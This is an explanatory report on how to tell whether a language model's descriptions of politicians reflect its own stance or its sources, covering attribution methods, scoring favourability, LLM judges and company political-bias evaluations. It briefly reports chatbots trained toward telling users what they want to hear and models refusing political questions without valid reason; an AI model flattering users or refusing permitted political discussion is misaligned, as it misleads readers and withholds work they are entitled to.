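# Whether a language model's descriptions of politicians reflect its own stance or its sources

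## What it means for a description to come from the model or from its sources

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. People use chatbots built on LLMs to learn about politicians, sometimes by asking an open question and sometimes by pasting in articles for a summary. In this report, a characterisation is any description, summary or assessment of a political figure that a model writes. An unfriendly characterisation of a senator may pass on what the articles said, repeat what the model absorbed in training, follow instructions that the user cannot see, or reflect the model's own leaning. A reader cannot tell from the finished text alone which of these explains it.

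In an invented example, a user gives a model three newspaper articles about a senator, Ellen Marlow, and asks for a one-paragraph profile. The first article reports that Marlow filed her yearly financial disclosure seven weeks late and twice declined to discuss a family trust. It also quotes the challenger for her seat as saying "she has been evasive about her finances". The second is a friendly piece about her work on farm policy. The third is a column that never uses the word "evasive" but describes Marlow as "brushing aside" questions that she "has yet to answer". The model's profile includes the sentence "she has been evasive about her finances" without mentioning the challenger.

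### Where the word could have come from

Two possible sources of the description are in the supplied text, meaning the documents that a user places in the prompt or that a search tool fetches. The model may have copied the challenger's word. It may also have condensed the columnist's tone into an adjective, in which case no single phrase in the column matches the profile.

Training gives a description two more possible origins. The first is pretraining. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers adjust a neural network's numerical weights until it predicts each next word fragment well across an internet-scale collection of text, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Its background knowledge is what it has learned and can use without any supplied text. Marlow is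 fictional, so no training text mentions her, but plenty of it discusses senators, late filings and family trusts, often with the word "evasive" nearby. For a real senator, the training data would also include years of friendly and hostile coverage.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations and adjust it toward the responses that human raters rank higher. Some also write down the character they want, as Anthropic does for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. In a separate note on character training, Anthropic writes that it sometimes encouraged particular values but tried to avoid giving Claude narrow views or opinions, preferring broad traits such as a readiness to disagree with positions Claude finds unethical, extreme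 or mistaken. A broad trait can still affect the choice of a single word. A model that post-training has made forthright might describe a politician as "evasive" rather than write that the politician "has not answered".

The remaining possible sources of the description are in the prompt, outside the articles. Most chatbots have a system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users usually do not see. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes an early form, a preamble that sketches the chatbot's character, followed by sample dialogue. An operator who runs a watchdog website might instruct the model to treat officeholders with suspicion. Cues about the reader can also affect the description. If the user mentioned volunteering for the challenger, the model may have written what such a person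 would like to read. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) describes chatbots as being rewarded in training first for good predictions and then for telling people what they want to hear.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, write that design choices can build an ideological view into a model, deliberately or by accident, including the selection and curation of training data, learning from human feedback, system prompts and other guardrails. A description can also have more than one origin. The challenger may have supplied the word, while post-training made the model ready to state it flatly.

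### Support and causation

Someone who doubts the sentence about Marlow might ask whether the articles support it, and also whether they caused the model to write it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that "attribution" means finding a citation in one field and finding an influential training document in another. They call a source corroborative if it backs a claim in the output by one of three standards. Exact match requires the claim to appear word for word in the source, valid paraphrase requires the source to contain the same content in other words, and textual entailment requires the claim to follow from the source. These tests compare only the claim and the source, so the articles would support a sentence about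 Marlow equally well whether the model or Marlow's own press office wrote it.

A source is contributive if it affected the model's output. To test this, we compare the model's answer with the one it would have given if its developers had trained it without that source. In one version of the test, the source contributed to a claim if the new answer no longer supports the claim. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document from the training data changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", that document contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. Their definition covers only training documents. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the idea to the prompt. It divides the supplied text into documents, paragraphs, sentences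 or even words, and scores each part for its importance to the response.

Articles can support a description without causing the model to use it. Suppose the first reporter had also documented three contradictory answers from Marlow about who controls the trust. Most readers would accept that as support for "evasive". Now suppose the user reruns the request without that article, then without any of the three articles, and the model still writes "evasive" each time. The articles support the word, but the model would have used it anyway, and a fact-checker comparing the profile with the articles would find nothing wrong.

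The reverse happens when the model misreads a passage, which then causes a claim it doesn't support. Suppose the reporter had written that Marlow accused *her challenger* of being evasive about *his* finances, and the model mixed up the two people. Deleting the passage would remove the claim, so the passage caused it, although no article backs it. *ContextCite* describes the general pattern, in which a search for support may find nothing while a search for causes leads to the passage the model misinterpreted.

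Deleting sources one at a time can fail to show what caused a description. If the challenger's quotation and the column would each have been enough to produce "evasive", removing either one alone changes nothing, and an investigator will wrongly conclude that neither contributed. Checking whether the supplied text supports each claim can also miss the model's influence, because it doesn't test how the model selected its facts. A summary is faithful when the supplied text supports it, so a model could write a faithful profile of Marlow by choosing the four least flattering facts out of forty.

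### Own-voice and attributed claims

The challenger called Marlow evasive, and the model repeated the words exactly but left out who said them. "Marlow has been evasive about her finances" is an own-voice claim, a judgement presented as fact with no speaker named. "Marlow's challenger calls her evasive about her finances" is an attributed claim, a judgement credited to someone else.

The result depends heavily on which standard of support a checker uses. The own-voice sentence passes an exact-match test because the same words appear in the first article, inside quotation marks, but it fails a test of textual entailment, since a rival's accusation does not establish that the accusation is true. Worledge and colleagues describe an older test that helps with such cases: a source P supports a statement s if a person would accept the sentence "According to P, s". A person would accept "According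 to the first article, Marlow's challenger says she has been evasive", but not "According to the first article, Marlow has been evasive". The late filing and the refusals might persuade some readers that she has, but the reporter left that inference to them.

Naming a speaker does not by itself make a profile even-handed. The model still chooses whom to quote, and "critics say" can make one electoral rival sound like several people. A judgement in the model's own voice also does not always reflect the model's own lean. If all three journalists had called Marlow evasive in their own voices, a summary that called Marlow evasive without attribution would represent the articles fairly, even if the articles themselves were unfair.

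### A notation for the possible causes

A favourability score is a number for how positive or negative a text is toward a named figure. Write it as *v*, and let it depend on five things:

*v* = *v*(*S*, *e*, *p*, *u*, *m*)

*S* is the supplied text, *e* is the figure described, and *p* is the instructions, including the system prompt, the user's request and the language of both. *u* is whatever the prompt reveals about the reader, and *m* is the model after pretraining and post-training. A model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same five inputs yield a somewhat different profile on each run, and *v* should be an average over many runs.

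Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 politically relevant people without giving them any article. The supplied text *S* was therefore empty, so any slant in the descriptions must have come from the other four inputs. To measure slant, they gave each description back to the model that had written it, in a fresh conversation, and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

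In Marlow's case, the quotation and the columnist's tone are in *S*, the model's background knowledge and post-training are in *m*, the system prompt is in *p*, and the cues about the reader are in *u*. An experimenter can change one input and keep the others fixed. Changing only the politician's name in the articles measures the name effect, and removing or altering a passage measures the passage effect.

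A stance is what remains when *S* is held fixed, so identifying one takes a comparison. As an invented example, let *v* run from −1 to 1, and suppose one model's profiles of Marlow average −0.4. That score alone is not evidence of a stance, because a summary of critical articles should be critical. If a second model with the same articles, instructions and reader averages −0.1, the articles cannot explain the gap of 0.3. At least one of the two models must have contributed something, although the gap does not show which.

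There is little reason to expect *v* to be a sum of one term for the articles and another for the model. A model might describe senators of both parties in the same neutral terms when it has no articles, but when given a hostile quotation, repeat it without attribution for one party and name the speaker for the other. The lean would then appear only when the supplied text contained such a quotation.

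### Whether a model can have a stance

The word "stance" suggests a holder, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether a language model holds views at all.

Shanahan and colleagues think it is better to say that a chatbot plays a part. The base model has learned from text by people of every persuasion, and the prompt and conversation narrow down which sort of character is talking. They compare this to twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. On their account, the model doesn't commit to a single character either. They attribute beliefs to the character, and say that the base model has no "true authentic voice" and that it is "role-play all the way down". A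 model that calls Marlow evasive when prompted as a political briefer might therefore call her private when prompted as her biographer.

Their paper concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how far the metaphor still applies after fine-tuning, which every commercial chatbot has undergone. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), which sorts the various role-play theories, adds that Shanahan later allowed that some chatbots may be best interpreted in terms of beliefs and intentions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a more recent theory of the same family that gives more weight to post-training. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. It ascribes beliefs, goals and values to the Assistant but treats ascribing them to the underlying network as fraught, and it leaves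 open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the theory is right, a dislike of secretive senators could be a trait of the Assistant, and it would then recur across conversations, unlike a role that a user assigns temporarily.

Some experimental evidence supports that difference. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property (here, whether a statement is true) from a model's internal activations. On its scale, 0 marked the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Prompting a model to be the character changed what it wrote but left its internal representation of truth largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the score of falsehoods that the character would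 have believed by only 0.05 in the larger model they tested, and the model stood by such claims under challenge 14% of the time. A deeper method of character training raised the score by 0.124, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. So a model can adopt a character's views to different degrees, and training can instil them more deeply than a short instruction does. However, the researchers acknowledge that their probe may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also tested only factual statements, so the results may not extend to evaluations like "evasive".

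Other philosophers, called functionalists, hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). If that role consists only of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, systems built on language models can have beliefs and desires. They may not on versions of functionalism that require a human-like internal constitution. Goldstein and Levinstein examine two traditions. Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs when beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Representationalists also require an internal state that represents the world and plays the right causal part in what the system does.

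Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to both. If a slight rewording turns "evasive" into "careful", it is hard to say what the model believes about Marlow. They sketch two possible replies to this threat. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the variation might hide a steady goal, such as pleasing the user. In the second case, the model would have a stable attitude toward readers, with no view of Marlow behind it. They leave the question open.

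Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the worry about instability into a measurement. They put 16 different questions to a model about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, asking in some for a probability, in others for a yes-or-no decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link is

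logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and α and β are constants fitted to each question. The formula is deliberately rigid, since a sufficiently flexible one could fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models the predictions put the withheld answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse.

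That weakens the objection that models are too erratic for talk of beliefs to be useful. It gives less support to the idea that a model has a political stance. The three domains were screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the outcomes of social science experiments, all of which have a right answer, and the model formed each belief from the case in the prompt. A model could read every document perfectly consistently without adding a political lean of its own.

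Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which also avoids the question of what a "real" belief is. In Berger and Dung's account of the term, a system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever is going on inside. Chalmers ties these states to individual conversation threads rather than to the abstract model. On that view, each thread about Marlow has its own quasi-view of her, and a stance is a regularity across the threads that one model produces.

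Another objection concerns where a lean came from. If a model describes senators with family trusts distrustfully because journalists do, perhaps the distrust belongs to the journalists and the model only relays it. The usual reply is that people inherit views too. A woman who votes as her parents did still holds her own opinions. Goldstein and Levinstein use a related argument against the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that merely recombine patterns from their training text. They observe that human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern learning, yet nobody concludes that humans understand nothing. Millière and Buckner warn of a similar mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that predicting text is all a model does from the fact that developers trained it to predict text.

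These arguments concern understanding and other capacities, so applying them to political leanings is an extension. The analogy with inherited views is also imperfect. The parents in the example passed on one outlook, whereas the training data includes text by both Marlow's admirers and her enemies, and a prompt can elicit either view. A person can also reconsider. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that something counts as a belief only if its holder can revise it given strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to evidence within a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed. One could test this by adding a fourth article reporting that Marlow has published her complete tax returns. If the model still calls her "evasive", the lean looks more like a reflex than a considered view, though people also have such reflexes.

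Tracing a political lean to the training data explains how the model came to have it, but does not show that the model lacks it. Asking the model is unlikely to settle the matter, since *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) finds the current evidence insufficient to show that models monitor their own internal states.

### A working definition of stance

Stance can be measured before the philosophical questions are settled. A stance is a stable tendency to evaluate a figure or party favourably or unfavourably that the supplied text does not explain. In the notation, it is a difference in *v* that remains when *S* is fixed, comes from *m*, and persists through ordinary changes in *p* and *u*. Someone who favours the role-play account can read *m* as the character that post-training produced.

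A stance in this sense need not be an error, because accurate background knowledge about a real senator could justify it. The definition doesn't require a neutral point to measure from. Buyl and colleagues, citing philosophers who consider ideological neutrality ill-posed, also decline to judge which models are neutral. If the model stops calling Marlow "evasive" when the operator deletes an instruction to distrust officeholders, the instruction was responsible. If the model uses the word for Marlow but not for a colleague from the other party whose name replaces hers in the same three articles, and this difference persists across rewordings and readers, then the model has a stance, regardless of where it acquired it.

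## Scoring how favourable a description is, and against what standard

A stance appears as a difference in the favourability score *v*, so an investigator needs a way to score a paragraph about a politician. The available methods can give the same paragraph different scores, and some introduce bias. The investigator also needs a benchmark to compare the score with, because a politician may deserve a low score.

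### Tone and favourability toward a named figure

Suppose a model writes this about Ellen Marlow, the invented senator:

> The collapse of the Harrow dam killed eleven people and left hundreds homeless. Marlow had warned regulators about the cracks two years earlier. She spent the night of the flood finding beds for stranded families. The governor, who had slashed the inspection budget, has shamefully refused to release the records.

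The simplest scoring programs count words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. If *P* and *N* are the two counts, the overall tone is (*P* − *N*)/(*P* + *N*), which runs from −1 to 1. The paragraph about Marlow has "collapse", "killed", "homeless", "stranded", "shamefully" and several more negative words, and almost no positive ones, so its tone comes out close to −1 even though it flatters him.

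Target sentiment is the attitude a text conveys toward one named figure, whatever the mood of the rest. To score it, a coder finds every sentence about the figure, including those that use only a pronoun or a title, and decides whether each puts the figure in a good light, a bad light or neither. If *F*, *U* and *O* count the favourable, unfavourable and neutral sentences, then

*v* = (*F* − *U*)/(*F* + *U* + *O*)

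Both sentences about Marlow are favourable, so *v* = 1 for Marlow. For the governor, *v* = −1. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) score models' views on political statements similarly in *Only a Little to the Left*, subtracting the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. The formula for *v* gives a faint compliment as much weight as an account of heroism, which is one reason to prefer a graded scale, such as the five-point one Buyl and colleagues used.

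Coders also need a rule for damaging facts in neutral language. Coders who score the wording of "Marlow filed her financial disclosure seven weeks late" will mark it neutral, while those who score its likely effect on a reader will mark it unfavourable. Attributed claims need a rule too. If a model changes "she has been evasive" to "her challenger calls her evasive", it no longer endorses the claim, but a single favourability score may barely change. Scoring attributed claims separately from those made in the model's own voice is safer.

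Much of the published work scores how far left or right an answer is on an issue such as immigration, rather than how favourably it describes a politician. The lessons about scoring carry over to politicians, but the results may not, because a model could favour one party's tax policy and still describe both parties' senators in the same terms.

### Human coders and trained classifiers

Human coding usually starts with written rules and at least two people who label the same texts independently. Cohen's kappa then measures their agreement beyond chance:

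κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two researchers on Faulborn's team labelled 264 model answers as agreeing with a political statement, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and reached a kappa of 0.68 before settling their disagreements by discussion. Coders would get the same kappa if they agreed on 80% of texts when 37.5% agreement was expected by chance. So even trained readers with four plain labels differed fairly often, and they would probably disagree more over labels like "evasive" or "guarded".

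Another approach is to ask a large sample of the public. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people in the United States rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, but Republicans saw a stronger slant, so the average rating depends partly on who is in the sample. The ratings also measure how the answers come across, which may differ from how accurate they are. Hall considers such surveys too expensive to run regularly.

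Researchers with tens of thousands of texts often train a classifier, a smaller program that learns to imitate human labels. Faulborn and colleagues had 88,110 answers to label. An off-the-shelf classifier performed poorly against their hand-labelled answers, so they trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of the researchers had labelled. It then reached 0.93 out of 1 on the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels. That figure covers only the answers on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. The researchers dropped the rest, about a third of the data. Dropping uncertain cases could matter in a study of politicians, because mildly slanted descriptions are likely to be the ones a classifier is unsure about. A classifier trained on one person's labels will also reproduce that person's blind spots.

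### LLM judges and their errors

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's text, usually by following written criteria called a rubric. It needs no training on labelled examples, can work out who "she" refers to, and can handle implied meaning better than a word list. But because the judge is also a language model, it may have a lean of its own.

Suppose a judge gives a description the score *v* + *b*, where *v* is how favourable the description is and *b* is the judge's own lean toward the politician. If *b* is 0.2 for Marlow and −0.1 for Tom Reyes, an invented senator from the other party, two equally favourable descriptions will score 0.3 apart, and an investigator may attribute the gap to the model that wrote them. If one judge scores two models' descriptions of Marlow, *b* is the same in both scores and cancels out of the difference. This fails if the judge also favours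 writing that resembles its own. It also fails if each model scores its own descriptions, as in the work of Buyl and colleagues, because a different judge then scores each model's descriptions.

As one check, an investigator can hide labels from the judge by replacing "Senator Marlow" with "the senator" and deleting the party, though a judge will still recognise a famous president from the surrounding facts. It also helps to hide which experimental condition produced a text. For instance, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, neither of which was told whether ChatGPT had personalised the answer.

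Using judges from different companies guards against the quirks of any one judge. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the same pairs of answers for equal treatment and agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If each grader passed nine pairs in ten at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and on that assumption 92% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.56. Agreement between models also doesn't establish accuracy, because companies train their models on overlapping text and two judges may share the same lean.

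Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* found that GPT-5 and Claude sometimes disagreed as judges in a test on 250 prompts because they read the rubric differently. GPT-5 passed some pairs of answers in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, and others in which one side got a clearer and more persuasive answer. Claude failed those pairs. A judge as lenient as GPT-5 might likewise treat a bland non-answer about Reyes as equal to a full description of Marlow.

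### How a stricter rubric changed one result

In 2026 The Washington Post tested chatbots on contested political questions and labelled each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of cases and both sides in 57%. The Post found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab describes as built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Either nearly every model leans left or something in the test pushed the scores to the left.

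A critic of the test reran it on two of the models and found signs of both. The Post had told the chatbots to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level, which left little room for a second viewpoint. Some questions also assigned the right a position that few conservatives hold, such as using the military to conquer territory for resources. The critic removed these features one at a time, and in the last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

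| Share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row counts an answer as presenting both sides even if it mentions one only to dismiss it, so Claude's answers could still lean even though that row seems to show no bias. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again under stricter criteria. When any preference between the sides counted as a lean, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left. But only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to discuss right-leaning arguments substantively.

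Loaded questions could still distort that count. One of the Post's questions was whether government should decide what colleges teach or whether "academic freedom" should prevail. An answer in favour of academic freedom would count as left-leaning, although many conservatives would give it too. Another rubric covered each answer's overall position, including the quality of its evidence, its framing and its concessions. On this rubric, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them moderately so, while 81.1% of Claude's were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left.

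When the critic checked the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases. In blinded comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of Claude Fable 5's labels, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The critic traced most of the disagreements to Claude's tendency to mark an answer as "both" when it mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. A third model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 90% of the disputed cases, and the critic agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of the 20 they reviewed by hand.

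These checks are good evidence that the judges could apply the Post's three labels. They support the stricter scores less strongly, because a judge that matches the Post's labels may still be unable to place an answer on a political spectrum. Each judge also came from the same company as one of the two models under test, and the human reviewer was the person making the argument. Still, the main result does not depend on small differences between judges. The Post's instructions and choice of questions greatly exaggerated how often the models gave only one side. A milder leftward preference remained, and it appeared much more often in GPT-5.5 than in Claude.

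### Three standards of neutrality

Equal treatment requires a model to describe two comparable figures equally favourably, so that *v* is the same for both. Fidelity to the supplied text requires a description to be about as favourable as the documents it summarises. The same judge can score both, and the difference should be near zero. Agreement with the factual record requires a description's claims to be true and its emphasis to fit what is known, whether or not the user's documents mention it.

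These standards can conflict. For example, a user might ask a model for a paragraph on each of two senators from different parties, Paul Renwick and Dana Holt. A jury has convicted Renwick of taking a bribe, and Holt has never been charged. The user supplies a flattering magazine profile of Renwick that omits the conviction and an angry column that calls Holt corrupt without evidence.

If a model follows the articles closely, its descriptions might score 0.5 for Renwick and −0.5 for Holt. If it follows the record, Renwick might score −0.5 because of the conviction, and Holt about 0.1. To give the senators equal scores, the model would have to leave out the conviction, play it down, or find something just as damaging about Holt. Each result would look biased to someone using a different standard.

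The equal scores are the hardest to defend here, because the senators differ in a way that matters. Equal treatment makes more sense for matched cases. An investigator could compare Renwick with a convicted politician from Holt's party, or put both names into the same article. Matching takes judgement, though, because people will disagree about whether a conviction for bribery, for example, is similar enough to one for breaking campaign finance law. Someone with a partisan aim could also choose pairs to suit it.

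Fidelity, by contrast, passes on whatever slant the articles have, and it gives no guidance when the user supplies no articles. How much it should count depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary of the two articles needs to learn that the columnist accuses Holt of corruption, while a paragraph that omitted Renwick's conviction would badly mislead someone who asks who these senators are.

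The record can settle whether a jury convicted Renwick, but not whether the conviction belongs in the first sentence or the last. It helps even less with disputes about values. Harrison reports Hall's example of the death penalty, where people might agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. Hall adds that readers may not see a factually correct answer as neutral, and that the answer they see as neutral may be incorrect. Hall also suspects that readers may take even a "just the facts" tone as bias. A neutral answer could also favour the status quo, which some users would regard as a slant.

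A sensible paragraph for the user with the two articles would present the praise and the accusation as the writers' opinions, then add that a jury convicted Renwick and that the column contains no evidence against Holt. It would also identify the information that came from outside the articles. This paragraph would be faithful to both the articles and the record, but the two senators would still receive unequal scores.

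Adding the conviction could count as a stance, though a justified one. It would be a partisan stance only if the model did this selectively, for example by adding convictions for one party's senators but not the other's. Checking for that again requires matched pairs, this time of convicted senators.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses for five kinds of bias:

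- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI's category for the model's own opinions, "personal political expression", closely matches the distinction between own-voice and attributed claims. This category was one of the three most common forms of bias, along with uneven coverage and emotional escalation. If a model wrote in its own voice that Marlow was evasive, the claim would fit naturally here.

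OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. The rubric is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard do not score zero. However, the model GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, so a blind spot could lower its own score.

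OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often political answers are biased. If 0.1% of responses were political, for example, up to a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

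Anthropic's method applies the standard of equal treatment directly. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing sides. For example, one asks for a case for Republican health policy and the other asks for a case for Democratic health policy. A grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

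In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The scores do not compare the models alone, because Anthropic ran Claude with the Claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may therefore come from the instructions (*p*) rather than the model (*m*).

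A model can also treat both parties equally while writing one-sidedly. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. This is reasonable when users have asked for a persuasive essay, and two equally partisan essays do treat the parties alike, but an unprompted profile of a senator needs a different test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 updates the company's figures. These are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from more equal handling of requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The grader was again a Claude model.

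A later Anthropic post, dated 14 October, gives Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 an even-handedness score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The machine-run site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score. In the site's own test of 36 pairs, a judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

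Anthropic and OpenAI mainly test how models handle political topics. Neither scores how favourably a model describes named politicians, so a model could score 99% on Anthropic's test and still describe one party's senators more warmly than the other's. Neither company checks whether a summary keeps the slant of the documents in the prompt, and OpenAI's evaluation also excludes web search.

### Neutrality as a condition of US government purchasing

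In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on which AI systems federal agencies may buy. Fortune (2025) reported that the order barred systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI, and called for models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

The order thus combined at least two standards. Truthfulness and accuracy concern the factual record, while nonpartisanship suggests equal treatment of the parties. If a supplier's model describes Renwick and Holt accurately, it could meet the first standard, but Renwick's party could still complain under the second. In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

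## Descriptions written with no document supplied

When a user asks about a politician without providing an article, the supplied text *S* is empty and the model answers from its background knowledge. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of such answers. Others have asked models directly whether they approve of a leader, or told them to write criticism of one. The results seem to conflict, because models rate democratic leaders above authoritarian ones but write criticism of the democratic leaders more readily.

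### The largest set of descriptions

Buyl and colleagues published the final version of their study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They queried the models between 11 November and 12 December 2024, so the evidence is two years old.

The 3,991 "political persons" came from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers kept people born after 1850 who were still alive or had died after 1920, and who had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They then filtered these people by a popularity score based on Wikipedia, with a threshold that depended on occupation. They kept all 234 social activists, political scientists and diplomats. The 2,137 politicians and soldiers had to pass a low threshold, and the 533 people in professions such as law, journalism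 and philosophy had to pass a higher one. The remaining 1,087 came from all other occupations and include the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

Buyl and colleagues give an example in which they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Claude replied that Snowden was a former National Security Agency contractor who leaked classified information about surveillance programmes and set off a global debate about privacy. In a fresh conversation, the researchers presented this text to Claude as something "someone" had written, and Claude rated the writer's attitude to Snowden as "neutral".

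The researchers chose this wording after trials on 200 people. When they added a question about the person's morals between the two steps, models often refused to answer. Asking for the rating in a new conversation reduced refusals considerably.

Not every model supports every language, so the 19 models gave 77 combinations of model and language, with 307,307 rated descriptions in total. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each description with the Wikipedia summary in the same language, and they discarded the 14% that did not match or that contained a refusal. For instance, the Chinese model Baichuan had described Dmitry Pavlov as a physiologist known for his work with dogs, and a content filter had blocked Gemini's answer about Jeffrey Epstein. After smaller cuts, 257,417 descriptions of 3,978 people remained.

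To look for patterns, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. This let them average a model's scores over everyone with the same tag. They spot-checked the tags but did not test them systematically against human judgement. Tagging errors would affect every model equally, so they could hide a pattern but would be unlikely to create a difference between two models.

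### Differences by language and by developer

All the comparisons by language and region are relative, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag and for each language or region. If answers in Russian "favour" a group of people, they describe it more positively than answers in other languages do, but the descriptions may still be negative.

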